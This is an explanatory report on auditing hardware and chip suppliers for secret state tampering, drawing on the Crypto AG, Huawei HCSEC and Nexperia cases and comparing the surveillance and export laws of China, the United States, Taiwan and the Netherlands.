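Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. American and German intelligence services became its joint owners in 1970, according to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation (GPDel). They hid their ownership behind a foundation registered in Liechtenstein (Swissinfo, *Investigation opened into Swiss encryption firm linked to CIA*). Some of the company's machines had strong encryption, and others had weakened encryption that the services could break. The Germans left in 1993, and the CIA stayed until 2018 (DW, *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm*).

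Swiss federal police tried to establish who owned the company in 1994 and 1995, after one of its salesmen had spent nine months in an Iranian prison and the press had reported his story. They questioned the salesman and 20 current and former employees, directors and advisers. They traced the company's ownership to a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital, but their final report said they had been unable to identify the true owners. GPDel concluded that the police had used every means available to them. Switzerland's own foreign intelligence service had known who the owners were since autumn 1993 but kept this from the police and from ministers. A commercial auditor, with fewer powers than the police, would probably not have found the owners either.

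But an auditor could have rejected Crypto AG without finding them, because the company would have failed at least the first, second and sixth business-practice criteria. A buyer that refused to buy critical equipment from companies with no identifiable owner would have avoided Crypto AG without knowing of the CIA's involvement.

Such a rule would also turn away honest companies, since families use foundations for tax and inheritance. Suppose an intelligence service secretly controls one supplier in 1,000, and auditors fail to trace the owners of 90 percent of controlled suppliers and 5 percent of honest ones. An untraceable owner then raises the probability of secret control from 0.1 percent to only about 1.8 percent. If a former senior engineer also makes a detailed accusation that is 40 times as likely at a controlled company as at an honest one, the probability rises to about 42 percent.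 These figures are invented, and the second step treats the two signs as independent, but they illustrate how much stronger weak evidence becomes when combined.

The Swiss authorities had several such pieces of evidence. In 1977 Crypto AG's former head of research and development told the police that German and American intelligence services owned the company and ordered it to weaken the machines it exported. Army communications specialists obtained a suspect machine in 1982. A year later they could neither prove nor rule out tampering, but they had found that the circuit did not match the user documentation. GPDel found no record of what the police did with this result.

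An ownership audit would not detect a respectable businessman who secretly held the shares for someone else. The auditor should therefore also ask the engineers whether different customers receive different versions of the product, and why. This question would have been central at Crypto AG, which sold weakened encryption machines to some customers and secure ones to others, although the company could have lied.

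GPDel believes the Swiss government never received weak machines. It considers it important that Swiss authorities could check their machines and even influence the design, and concludes that this is possible only with suppliers that develop and produce in Switzerland. Crypto AG's foreign customers also bought from a Swiss manufacturer but lacked this access. A local supplier makes such access easier to get but doesn't guarantee it.

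### Managers, staff and sites

Even if a supplier's owner is honest, a single manager may be able to do a lot of damage. The auditor asks for the organisation chart, a list of the directors' other posts, the bonus plans and the minutes of meetings about security. Most importantly, the auditor checks whether anyone can approve a firmware release or a change to the masks alone. If bonuses depend only on output and delivery dates, staff have a reason to skip checks. The auditor can also ask for the records of the last shipment that someone held back over a security problem. If there are none, the supplier may not have had any such problems, or it may have shipped despite them.

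To verify site security, auditors need floor plans, badge records, visitor logs and the results of background checks, not just written policies. Auditors can also use payroll records to identify people who left in the past year, then check when their badges and computer accounts stopped working. If 5 percent of leavers kept their access, a random sample of ten would have a 40 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95^10). A 95 percent chance requires 59 names. The same arithmetic applies to opening chips, but checking names is far cheaper.

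### Layouts, wafers and keys

An auditor can check how a supplier handles designs by following one chip through the records. The hash of the layout that the designer approved should match the hash of the file that the mask house used. Logs should list everyone who opened the file between approval and mask-making, and the foundry should be able to show the auditor each mask or a record of its destruction.

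Counting wafers can expose overproduction. Suppose a foundry processes 1,000 wafers with 500 chips each, and 90 percent of the chips pass their tests. That should yield 450,000 good chips and 50,000 rejects. If the customer received 440,000, the foundry has to account for the other 10,000, and also for the rejects, which somebody could sell as good. A dishonest foundry could hide the missing chips by reporting that only 88 percent had passed, so the auditor should compare the reported figure with the raw logs from the test machines.

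The supplier should keep its firmware-signing key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that makes signatures but never releases the key, and should require two people to authorise each use. The auditor checks that every signature in the module's log corresponds to a firmware version the supplier released, because a signature without one might belong to a malicious update. If the supplier loads secret keys into the chips, the auditor also compares the number of keys with the number of chips and looks for copies of the keys left on the loading equipment.

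A supplier could forge any one of these records. It is much harder to forge the payroll, badge system, test logs and shipping documents so that they all agree, particularly if other companies hold some of them.

### Subcontractors, incidents and follow-up

Outside design houses scored worst in Sisejkovic and colleagues' ranking of opportunities to insert a Trojan, so an audit that covers only the supplier misses a large part of the risk. The auditor asks for the name of every company that handled the design, masks, chips or keys, and compares the list with the supplier's payments. The supplier needs to explain any payment for layout work to a company missing from the list. CSIS also looks for binding security and quality commitments from component makers. The auditor should read the contracts containing these commitments and any audits the supplier has carried out under them, and visit the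 subcontractors with the most access.

The incident history should cover break-ins, lost equipment, returned parts and reported flaws, with the dates when the supplier learned of each one and fixed it. Buyers can check the list against published security advisories, court cases and customers' complaints. A supplier that looks for problems will find more of them, so a long list is not necessarily bad. Faults that keep coming back, or a pattern of customers always finding them first, are more worrying.

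Each audit finding needs a person responsible for fixing it, a deadline and a new test afterwards. The buyer should decide beforehand which findings will stop deliveries, because it will be under pressure to accept excuses once production depends on the part.

### What existing certificates cover

A small buyer will usually get a certificate instead of its own audit. The costs in the table are order-of-magnitude estimates, and actual costs vary greatly with the size of the job.

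| Regime | What the assessors examine | Who pays | How long it lasts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | One version of a product and, for secure chips, the sites that develop and make it | The vendor | Usually up to five years; about two for site audits | Often hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How a company manages information security, within a scope it chooses | The company | Three years, with yearly checks | Often tens of thousands of dollars |
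| Trusted Supplier Program | The people and procedures of companies that supply chips for US defence | The US government runs the assessment; the company pays for the changes it must make | As long as the company stays on the official list | Mostly the cost of secure premises, vetted staff and separate handling |

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products. The vendor writes a security target, which lists the threats the product should withstand and the functions that counter them. A licensed laboratory tests the product against this document, and a national agency reviews the laboratory's work before issuing the certificate. For chips such as those in bank cards and passports, evaluators also visit design offices and factories to see how they protect designs and keys. These visits are the closest most buyers will get to an audit of a chip's production.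 Buyers still have to read the security target, because the certificate does not cover threats the vendor left out, and check that the certified version is the one they are being sold.

Certification can also miss serious mistakes. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and colleagues found that certified security chips from Infineon had been generating weak encryption keys for years. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards that used the chips.

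ISO/IEC 27001 certificates are more common but less informative. They show that a company has a system for managing risks to its information, but not that its products are secure. A certificate might cover the head office but not the factory, so the buyer should ask for the statement of scope and the list of controls the company applies.

The Trusted Supplier Program comes closest to the audit described above. The US Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) accredits companies for particular steps, such as design, manufacture, packaging or testing. An executive at Plexus, which obtained accreditation, said the programme's purpose was to verify the integrity of companies that design, make and distribute chips for national security (Evertiq's *Plexus now a trusted supplier for the US department of defense*). The Trusted Foundry Program's website listed 49 accredited suppliers in February 2017.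 Chen and Shen's *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms* reports 82 in early 2024, 16 of them with foundry services, and 83 by that September.

The growth in the number of accredited companies helps buyers less than it appears to, because a chip needs an accredited company at every step and few of these companies run a foundry. DMEA publishes a current list of accredited companies, which buyers should check instead of relying on a supplier's old press release. DMEA notes that a listing means it has examined the company, not that it endorses it. Accreditation is still axiomatic evidence, and people disagree about whether the Pentagon should measure the chips instead.

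### Britain's laboratory for Huawei equipment

One of the most thorough audits of a hardware supplier on public record took place in Banbury, England. Huawei opened a laboratory there in November 2010 so that British specialists could examine the equipment it sold to telephone companies. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) belonged to Huawei and agreed its yearly budget with the company, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, directed its work. GCHQ also led the appointment of senior staff, and permanent employees needed the same clearance as intelligence officers. From 2014 a board of officials, telephone companies and Huawei executives oversaw the centre and reported on it every year.

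HCSEC had 39 staff at the end of 2019. That year it evaluated 42 products and four complete network installations, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). That is a little under one person-year per product, before counting the other reports staff wrote. Staffing seems to have been a tighter constraint than money, because skilled people who could also pass the security vetting were hard to find. The budget for 2018 was 160 percent of the previous year's, though part of the increase paid for a move to new premises.

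The centre's staff could read Huawei's source code, and they mostly found carelessness. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) describes software for a mobile base station that contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions, plus 304 partial copies. A later release had only six complete copies but still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. Huawei's own rules banned certain unsafe functions for copying data in memory, but on one circuit board that handled traffic from outside, about 11 percent of the direct calls to copying functions used the unsafe kind. Some programmers had redefined the name of a safe function so that it ran the unsafe one.

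NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state was responsible for these defects, but any capable attacker could have used them. HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the telephone companies in 2018 alone. When Huawei repaired a set of critical flaws the next year, its engineers added a command that switched off other protections.

It was harder still to show that the code in Banbury was the code running in British networks. HCSEC wanted to build each product from its source code and check that the result was equivalent to the program Huawei had shipped. The first attempt, in 2011, failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the code. Huawei promised the full code in 2016, but its build computers contained leftovers from earlier products, and some of its tools could produce different programs from the same source. In 2018 HCSEC had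 a repeatable build of one product, but no British operator could install that build because it was incompatible with their other software. The HCSEC Oversight Board called matching source code to shipped programs "currently impractical at any useful scale".

By the end of 2019 HCSEC had verified eight builds, and Huawei had promised to make matching possible for all network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. But each match still took a special project. Telephone companies also ran different versions of the same equipment. Four of them used five versions of one 5G base station, so HCSEC had to examine each version separately.

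The board became less confident as it learned more. In 2016 it advised that any risks "have been sufficiently mitigated" (*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016)). Two years later it could give only "limited assurance" (Computing, *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware*), and it used the same words in 2019 and 2020. It could give even this limited assurance only because HCSEC's work had made the defects fairly well understood in Britain. The 2021 report noted good progress on individual problems but no overall improvement in quality. Huawei executives sat on the board and agreed to these reports, which makes the criticism more credible.

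The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) announced orders to 35 operators to remove Huawei equipment from British 5G networks by the end of 2027. An earlier draft of the orders, the UK government's *Huawei Draft Designated Vendor Direction*, would have let operators use other Huawei equipment only if HCSEC had received it first, along with any information NCSC requested about the tools used to make it. The government has since replaced the oversight board with what it calls "stronger departmental governance arrangements" (TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*). Unless the department publishes reports like the board's, other buyers will lose a rare source of detailed evidence about a supplier.

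### From network equipment to chips

Checking that the delivered product matches the inspected one is harder for chips than for the Huawei software that HCSEC reviewed. HCSEC could at least rebuild a program in its own laboratory, but a chip buyer cannot manufacture a second chip to compare with the first. The buyer has to connect the reviewed RTL to the finished silicon through equivalence checks, layout hashes and microscope inspection. The auditor should ask for the exact files and tool versions behind each revision of a chip, and check that the supplier can reproduce the layout from them. For the chip's firmware, the buyer can ask for the same repeatable builds that HCSEC wanted.

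Chips are also harder to repair. A firmware update can work around some faults, but others require new masks and a replacement part. Britain had a similar problem with an outdated operating system in Huawei's equipment. The oversight board and the telephone companies demanded an upgrade path in 2018, but some of the circuit boards needed replacing, and at the start of 2021 a quarter of the affected boards still needed work.

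American sanctions then made Huawei's chips a problem for HCSEC. In May 2020 the United States extended its export controls to chips made to Huawei's designs with American technology. NCSC thought that if Huawei replaced these with chips designed and made without American tools, HCSEC would have to examine the new tools as well as the products, and might be unable to gain confidence in either. Even before the rule changed, replacement components had meant that HCSEC would need to do more hardware analysis, which might limit how many products it could cover.

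An audit of a chip supplier should therefore cover changes of design tools and foundries, and the buyer should treat such a change as a reason to repeat earlier checks. HCSEC needed dozens of vetted specialists, a cooperative supplier and the backing of an intelligence agency to examine one company's products, and it could still provide only limited assurance. A single chip buyer could not afford this, but the members of an industry association might be able to share the cost of auditing a few suppliers they all use.

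### Keeping the auditor independent

Vendors usually choose and pay the laboratories and certification bodies that assess them, so an assessor who is too strict may lose customers. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been paying their own pollution auditors. A central fund paid some auditors a fixed fee, officials assigned them to factories at random, and other inspectors rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their emissions. Chip audits require rarer skills, and random assignment would be difficult with few qualified auditors. But a group of buyers could still pay auditors from a common fund and commission occasional repeat audits.

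For HCSEC, the British government instead paid Ernst & Young to check each year whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters. In the audit for 2019, the firm found three cases in which HCSEC had released reports to Huawei before NCSC or the telephone companies formally received them. All three concerned minor issues, and HCSEC changed its software to send reports to everyone simultaneously. Six of nine hardware deliveries were late in 2020, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). A contractual matter that year also limited NCSC's freedom to choose which products HCSEC examined, and the board insisted that this must not happen.

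The board was satisfied with HCSEC's independence, and Ernst & Young found only small problems. But the audit did not cover the quality of HCSEC's technical work, access to its building and computers, or whether the whole arrangement was appropriate. Ernst & Young had also done the audit every year since 2014. NCSC reviewed the technical work, although it also directed HCSEC. A buyer copying this model should change the auditing firm from time to time and give the technical review to someone outside the programme.

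### Announced visits

If a supplier knows the date of a visit, it can tidy up, coach its staff and move sensitive work elsewhere. Unannounced visits are difficult in a chip factory, where visitors need safety training and escorts, but the contract can allow a few visits at one or two days' notice. Even on an announced visit, the auditor can keep the choice of samples secret until the last moment.

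In June 2018, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) checked Huawei's claims against its live development database during an oversight board meeting at the company's Shanghai site. Huawei first presented its process for managing software components, with evidence that its engineers followed it. NCSC's specialists then picked one component, OpenSSL, and had specific queries run on the database. The results showed that Huawei permitted an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including some with known flaws. At a foundry, an auditor could similarly pick a chip from the buyer's own stock and ask for its layout hash, mask records and test logs the same afternoon. Between visits, the supplier could regularly send the buyer's auditor copies of its access and signing logs, which would make it harder for the supplier to rewrite the logs later.

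### When the law gets in the auditor's way

American law hindered HCSEC, although the centre was in Britain and tested a Chinese company's equipment. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts access to American technology, and soon added Huawei's British company, to which HCSEC belonged. The listing delayed some of the centre's testing tools. The rule of May 2020 then threatened to stop Huawei from sending the centre any equipment or designs. Huawei and NCSC agreed to move HCSEC into a separate company that was not on the list, and did so that November. A buyer can plan for this risk by checking which countries' export controls apply to the auditor, the tools and the design files, and by obtaining any licences before the audit begins.

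The supplier's country may also restrict what data can leave it. China's Data Security Law of 2021, for example, forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. A private buyer's auditor is neither, but a supplier may still refuse to hand over records if a foreign government could later obtain the audit report. The buyer can hire locally licensed auditors who read the records on site and take away only their conclusions. It can also ask the supplier to keep signing keys and the relevant logs in a country where an auditor can inspect them.

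Local auditors are subject to the same government as the supplier, so they may not be free to report a secret government order. If the law prevents a check the buyer considers essential, the buyer should record that check as failed, even if the supplier was willing to allow it.

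## Assessing the law of the producing country

Even if an audit can't reveal a secret government order, the buyer can find out which orders the supplier's government is able to give.

The argument for assessing the producing country's law took shape in Europe's debate over Huawei's 5G equipment. Kleinhans (2019), in *5G vs. National Security*, a paper that Germany's foreign ministry helped to fund, argues that nobody can prove a complex product contains no backdoor. A telephone company therefore has to trust the manufacturer to repair weaknesses and not exploit them, and this trust has to last for as long as the company installs updates. Because the manufacturer answers to the state in which it operates, its trustworthiness depends heavily on that state's law, and Kleinhans concludes that trusting Huawei means trusting China.

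In *Whom to trust in a 5G world?*, Kleinhans (2019) adds that certificates and source-code reviews don't remove the problem. A certificate loses value each time the product is updated. A reviewer is unlikely to find a well-hidden backdoor among millions of lines of code, and a compiler, the program that turns source code into a working product, can add one after the review. Neither check helps if the vendor's staff can log in to the network for maintenance.

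Engineers can now prove some important properties of small processors, so the claim that nobody can prove a chip has no backdoor is too strong for these processors. Kleinhans's argument is strongest for chips that accept updates and weakest for simple parts that never change after delivery.

Kleinhans supports the argument with the example of Cisco, an American company. Researchers regularly found hard-coded passwords in its equipment, and the Snowden documents revealed the NSA's interceptions. Cisco's revenue in China fell by 21 percent in its 2015 financial year, but European countries kept buying. Kleinhans attributes this to their trust in American law and to a mutually beneficial relationship, and notes that Western manufacturers can fight their governments in court, as Apple did against the FBI.

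This explains why Europeans kept buying, but it doesn't show whether they were right to. The interceptions didn't require Cisco's help, so its right to go to court protected nobody. In Apple's case, the FBI wanted the company to write software that would weaken an iPhone's passcode protection. The case ended in 2016, when the FBI got into the phone another way, before any appeal court had decided whether the government could compel Apple to write it. Kleinhans's evidence about China has a similar gap. He describes three Chinese hacking campaigns, one of them against more than 140 companies, that relied largely on fraudulent emails, not on help from a manufacturer. They are good evidence of motive, but they don't show that China uses its manufacturers for hacking.

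### Questions a buyer can answer

A buyer can't measure how trustworthy a country is, but it can look up the answers to narrower questions:

- Can the state compel a company to cooperate in secret?
- Can the company contest the order in an independent court?
- Must the company report security flaws to the state before customers can fix them?
- Can the state stop exports?
- Does the state observe the limits on its powers in practice?

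The ten political criteria that CSIS's working group drew up for telecommunications suppliers cover some of this, but they mix it with other concerns.

| CSIS criterion | Bearing on tampering |
|---|---|
| 1. Elected government and separation of powers | Indirect: an opposition can expose abuses |
| 2. Independent judiciary | Direct: the supplier can contest an order |
| 3. Legal limits on government power over networks, with evidence that they have had an effect | Direct |
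| 4. Security partnership with the buyer's government | Indirect: affects the motive, not the power |
| 5. Record of protecting personal data | Slight |
| 6. Respect for human rights, free media | Indirect: journalists can expose abuses. Otherwise a political preference |
| 7. Buyers select the supplier on more than cost | None: concerns labour, trade and the environment |
| 8. Company and state depend on each other, for example through party officials in management or compelled intelligence work without appeal | Direct |
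| 9. Laws that mandate cooperation or give the government rights nobody can challenge | Direct |
| 10. Predatory trade practices | None: a matter of trade policy |

A buyer worried about tampering should give most weight to criteria 2, 3, 8 and 9. It may have good reasons to care about the others, but should not present a dislike of subsidies as a security finding. None of the ten criteria covers flaw reporting or export bans.

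The wording of criterion 9 is also ambiguous. If the phrase about challenges applies only to the government's special rights, any law that mandates cooperation counts against a supplier, and all four countries below have such a law. The criterion is more useful if it covers only duties that a company cannot contest.

The criteria also judge a supplier mainly by the country of its headquarters. That suits a company that does everything at home, but few chip companies do. Even for a company that does, the test can mislead, as with Crypto AG, which had its headquarters in Switzerland but belonged to foreign intelligence services.

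### Four countries compared

The table gives rough answers for four countries that matter in the chip trade, based on the main statutes and well-documented cases. A buyer with much at stake should have a local lawyer check the answers.

| | China | United States | Taiwan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret help for intelligence agencies | Any organisation or citizen | Communications companies, and others that a court names | Telecom and postal companies | Telecom companies, and anyone who can decrypt the data |
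| Independent review | None that a company can rely on | Yes, but largely in secret | Yes, with less protection for foreigners | Yes, before the agencies act |
| Flaws reported to the state first | Yes, within two days | No general duty | No general duty | Only flaws under attack, within 24 hours |
| Power to stop exports | Yes | Yes, including many chips made abroad | Yes | Yes |
| Public evidence on whether limits work | Very little | Much, including many violations | Some | Much |

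China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. The law also requires intelligence agencies to respect people's rights and stay within their authority. But it directs complaints to other state bodies, and China's Administrative Litigation Law bars courts from hearing suits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. In January 2017 the president of the Supreme People's Court publicly rejected judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea.

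Huawei has relied on an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun that no Chinese law allows the state to order a manufacturer to install a backdoor. That reading is defensible, because China's intelligence law does not mention altering products. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that the text matters less than whether a company could refuse. Kleinhans thinks it highly unlikely that a Chinese company could fight its government as Apple fought the US government. No Chinese company is publicly known to have contested an intelligence order in court, which supports his view.

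American powers are also broad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows a secret court to order communications carriers, landlords and any "other specified person" to give technical assistance with surveillance while protecting its secrecy. That phrase could include a chip company. Nobody outside the government knows whether the court has ever ordered a manufacturer to change a product. Section 702 of the act allows the government to direct communications providers to help it monitor foreigners abroad, without a separate warrant for each target. In 2024 Congress widened the class of providers to include many companies with access to communications equipment. A firm that only sells chips is probably not covered, but one that also manages its customers' devices remotely might be.

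The clearest difference from China is that American companies can and do resist. Yahoo contested an order under the law that preceded section 702, while the government was threatening it with fines of $250,000 a day. It lost in 2008, and the public learned most of the details only in 2014. The court has also criticised the agencies. One of its opinions, which the government released in 2023, described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of data from section 702 and other surveillance. The limits often failed, but someone was checking and eventually told the public. These checks protect a foreign buyer less than an American one, because section 702 exists to monitor foreigners abroad, such as the foreign buyer's staff.

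Taiwan's Communication Security and Surveillance Act normally requires a judge's warrant to intercept communications. In national security cases, the head of the intelligence service can issue the warrant, and needs a High Court judge's consent only if the target has registered residence in Taiwan. The act obliges telecom and postal companies to assist, and does not mention chipmakers. Taiwan's courts are independent, but its Constitutional Court barely functioned for most of 2025, after parliament raised the number of justices needed for a ruling while some seats were vacant.

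The Dutch intelligence law of 2017 requires telecom companies to help with interception and requires people who know how particular data are encrypted to help decrypt them. Before the intelligence agencies use their most intrusive powers, a commission made up mostly of experienced judges generally reviews the minister's permission and can block it. The commission publishes figures on its refusals.

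### Flaws and exports

Flaws in chips can take months to fix, so a state that learns of one first may have a long time to exploit it. Since September 2021, China has required manufacturers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days. In December 2021, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business after an engineer there reported the severe Log4j flaw to the software's maintainers without promptly telling the ministry.

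From September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers that sell digital products in the EU to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. This duty is narrower than China's and gives a government less of an advantage, since the attackers already know about the flaw. The United States imposes no general duty of this kind, but its agencies find flaws themselves and decide case by case whether to tell the manufacturer.

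All four states can stop exports, and all four have recently used that power on chips or chipmaking machines. US rules reach furthest because they cover many chips made abroad with American technology. In November 2024 a letter from the US Commerce Department stopped TSMC, Taiwan's largest foundry, from shipping some advanced chips to Chinese customers. The US export-control statute also exempts most such decisions from the usual court review of agency decisions. American courts would therefore help a foreign buyer much less against an export restriction than against a surveillance order.

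Taiwan restricted chip exports to South Africa in September 2025 during a diplomatic dispute, then suspended the restrictions two days later. At the end of 2023, the Dutch government partly revoked an export licence held by ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. China's clearest recent use of its power to restrict exports involved Nexperia.

### One chip under several legal systems

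Suppose an American firm designs the electricity company's network chip, a Taiwanese foundry makes it and a plant in China packages it. Each state has power over a different part of the work.

| Stage | State | What the state could order or do | What the buyer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and firmware | United States | Obtain the signing key, require technical help, stop sales | Who holds the key, and whether updates match reviewed source code |
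| Manufacture | Taiwan | Seek access to the layout, restrict exports | Samples against the layout |
| Packaging and testing | China | Add or swap parts, require an export licence | X-rays of the package, attestation, the plant's records |
| Manufacture, from abroad | United States | Forbid the foundry to supply a customer | Whether the chip uses American technology |

Power over a chip's firmware lasts longest because firmware can be updated after the chip is sold. China's power over this chip's contents ends when the chip leaves the packaging plant, unless something added there lets China interfere later. The United States could still demand a malicious update years later, if it has the legal power. A buyer that looked only at the packaging plant would focus on China, which has less time to interfere.

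Any one of the three states can stop supply of the chip. If each had a 2 percent chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one stop would be about 6 percent a year (1 − 0.98^3) and 45 percent over ten years. These rates are invented, and in reality one state's measure can provoke another's. The calculation still shows why each additional country on the route makes supply less secure, even if the buyer trusts that country.

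A company's ownership can make another state's law relevant, because a government may restrict a company on account of its parent. A buyer should therefore list the countries where the work takes place and those of the owner and the main tool suppliers.

### What rule-of-law indices measure

Some buyers will prefer a published score to reading statutes. The World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index uses surveys of residents and local experts to score more than 140 countries from 0 to 1 on eight factors: constraints on government, corruption, open government, fundamental rights, order and security, regulatory enforcement, civil justice and criminal justice. In recent editions the Netherlands has ranked in the top ten, the United States somewhat below 25th and China around 95th. The index doesn't include Taiwan, which is a serious gap for chip buyers. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators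 do include Taiwan, but they combine other organisations' surveys and ratings, and their rule-of-law score covers topics such as contracts, property rights, the police and crime.

An average can also obscure a low score on constraints on government, the factor that matters most here. The World Justice Project gives its eight factors equal weight, so a country that scored 0.9 on seven of them and 0.2 on constraints on government would get 0.81 overall, more than a country that scored 0.8 on everything. The first country's courts might enforce sales contracts very well but offer no protection against an intelligence agency. Even the separate score for constraints on government is weak evidence about intelligence powers, because survey respondents rarely know anything about secret orders.

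An index is useful for a first look at an unfamiliar country, and a very low score on civil justice is a warning that the buyer's contract may be hard to enforce. But buyers would not have foreseen the trouble at Nexperia from an index, because it began in a country near the top of the rankings.

### How Nexperia split in two

Nexperia makes transistors and other basic components, many of them for cars. It is based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands and employed about 14,000 people in 2025. The company grew out of the chip division of Philips, and the Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain and ships them to Asia for cutting, packaging and testing. About 70 percent of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite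 Control Dispute* (2026).

Nexperia's managers asked the Dutch economics ministry in late 2023 to help the company gain recognition as Dutch, after its Chinese ownership had caused problems with Western governments (van Gerven, 2025, *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*). The managers wanted an independent supervisory board and a Western shareholder. Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive, who also controlled its owner, Wingtech, called the plans unacceptable.

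The United States then increased its pressure by putting Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024. In September 2025 it adopted the Affiliates Rule, which extended such restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries (Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025)). Court papers show that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Zhang would almost certainly have to go. According to the papers, as reported in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025), Zhang also dismissed several managers and had Nexperia order $200 million of wafers from another of his companies, though it needed only about a third of them. The judges saw conflicts of interest and conduct that "bordered on recklessness".

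On 30 September 2025 the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act of 1952. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament from that November, says the minister acted because Zhang was moving equipment, money, technology and intellectual property to a foreign company that he controlled, and because there were plans to close or greatly reduce the European factories and research sites. The order allowed the minister to block decisions that could harm the company's production capacity, knowledge or continuity. It did not transfer ownership, and normal production was to continue.

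The Dutch power deserves the same scrutiny as the Chinese and American ones. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) observes that the act does not explain the powers the minister claimed or set criteria for using them, which appears to leave him wide discretion. In an earlier letter, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs says that it did not announce the order because the case was commercially sensitive, and published a statement only after third parties revealed the order on 12 October. A Volt party member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, later asked why the house had heard nothing until 14 October. Nexperia's customers could therefore have gone almost two weeks without knowing that a minister could veto the company's decisions.

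A court case began on 1 October, when some of Nexperia's directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, the company-law division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, for an inquiry. Within a week the court suspended Zhang, appointed a director with a casting vote and placed all but one of the shares under an administrator. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs told parliament in December that the state had joined the case and supported the directors' requests. The case was therefore less separate from the government's order than the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) suggests, since the update calls it "completely separate" and denies any responsibility for the court's measures. The state's open support for the directors does not show that the judges lacked independence.

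The minister also denied that other countries had pressured him. But the American rule very likely played a part, since, according to van Gerven, the order came one day after it became clear that the restrictions would reach Nexperia. Zhang's transfers could also have been a sufficient reason.

### China's export stop and the buyers

On 4 October China imposed an export control on Nexperia's Chinese sites, which then needed a licence to deliver to customers. Licences were slow to arrive, and the rules for getting them were uncertain. Customers ran short of chips, and some had to halt production, according to the minister's November letter. Nexperia's packaging plants in Malaysia and the Philippines kept delivering, so the location of the packaging plant had become more important to a car maker than the location of the headquarters.

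China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, blamed the Dutch side for the disruption. On 1 November the United States and China announced an agreement to resume exports, and by mid-November China was granting exemptions for civilian use (WorldECR's *China grants export exemptions for Nexperia, suspends US critical minerals ban* (2025)). Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, but Nexperia still had to inform him if it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from that November, so buyers of parts from Chinese-owned suppliers need to check whether it is now in force.

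Nexperia remained divided after the exemptions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, published in February 2026, describes a rift between the Chinese divisions and those in Europe and Southeast Asia that had severely disrupted production and put deliveries at serious risk. The court ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. It found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest without due care, and saw signs that Zhang had changed the strategy without internal consultation as sanctions approached. It did not rule on the minister's order. Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching Holding still owns the shares but has temporarily lost most of its voting rights.

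Meanwhile, the Chinese business looked for wafers elsewhere and, by September 2026, had resumed work at the Dongguan plant. A part with Nexperia's name and a familiar part number may therefore be made from another factory's wafers. Buyers should treat such parts as new products and repeat their tests. Nothing in the dispute indicates that anyone has tampered with a chip, but the change of source alone could affect reliability.

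### Where the dispute stands

By December 2026 the parties had disputes under way in several places. Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*, Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) and Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) report the main claims for money.

| Claimant and opponent | Forum | Claim | Latest known position |
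|---|---|---|---|
| Wingtech against the Netherlands | Arbitration under the Dutch-Chinese investment treaty | Up to $8 billion | Wingtech was pursuing arbitration in January 2026 |
| Wingtech against Nexperia and its managers | Court in Dongguan | About $1.2 billion and the return of control | The court froze Nexperia assets worth over $300 million in August 2026 |
| Nexperia against Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese units | Court in Amsterdam | $2 billion for building a rival supply chain | Wingtech rejected the claim in November 2026 |

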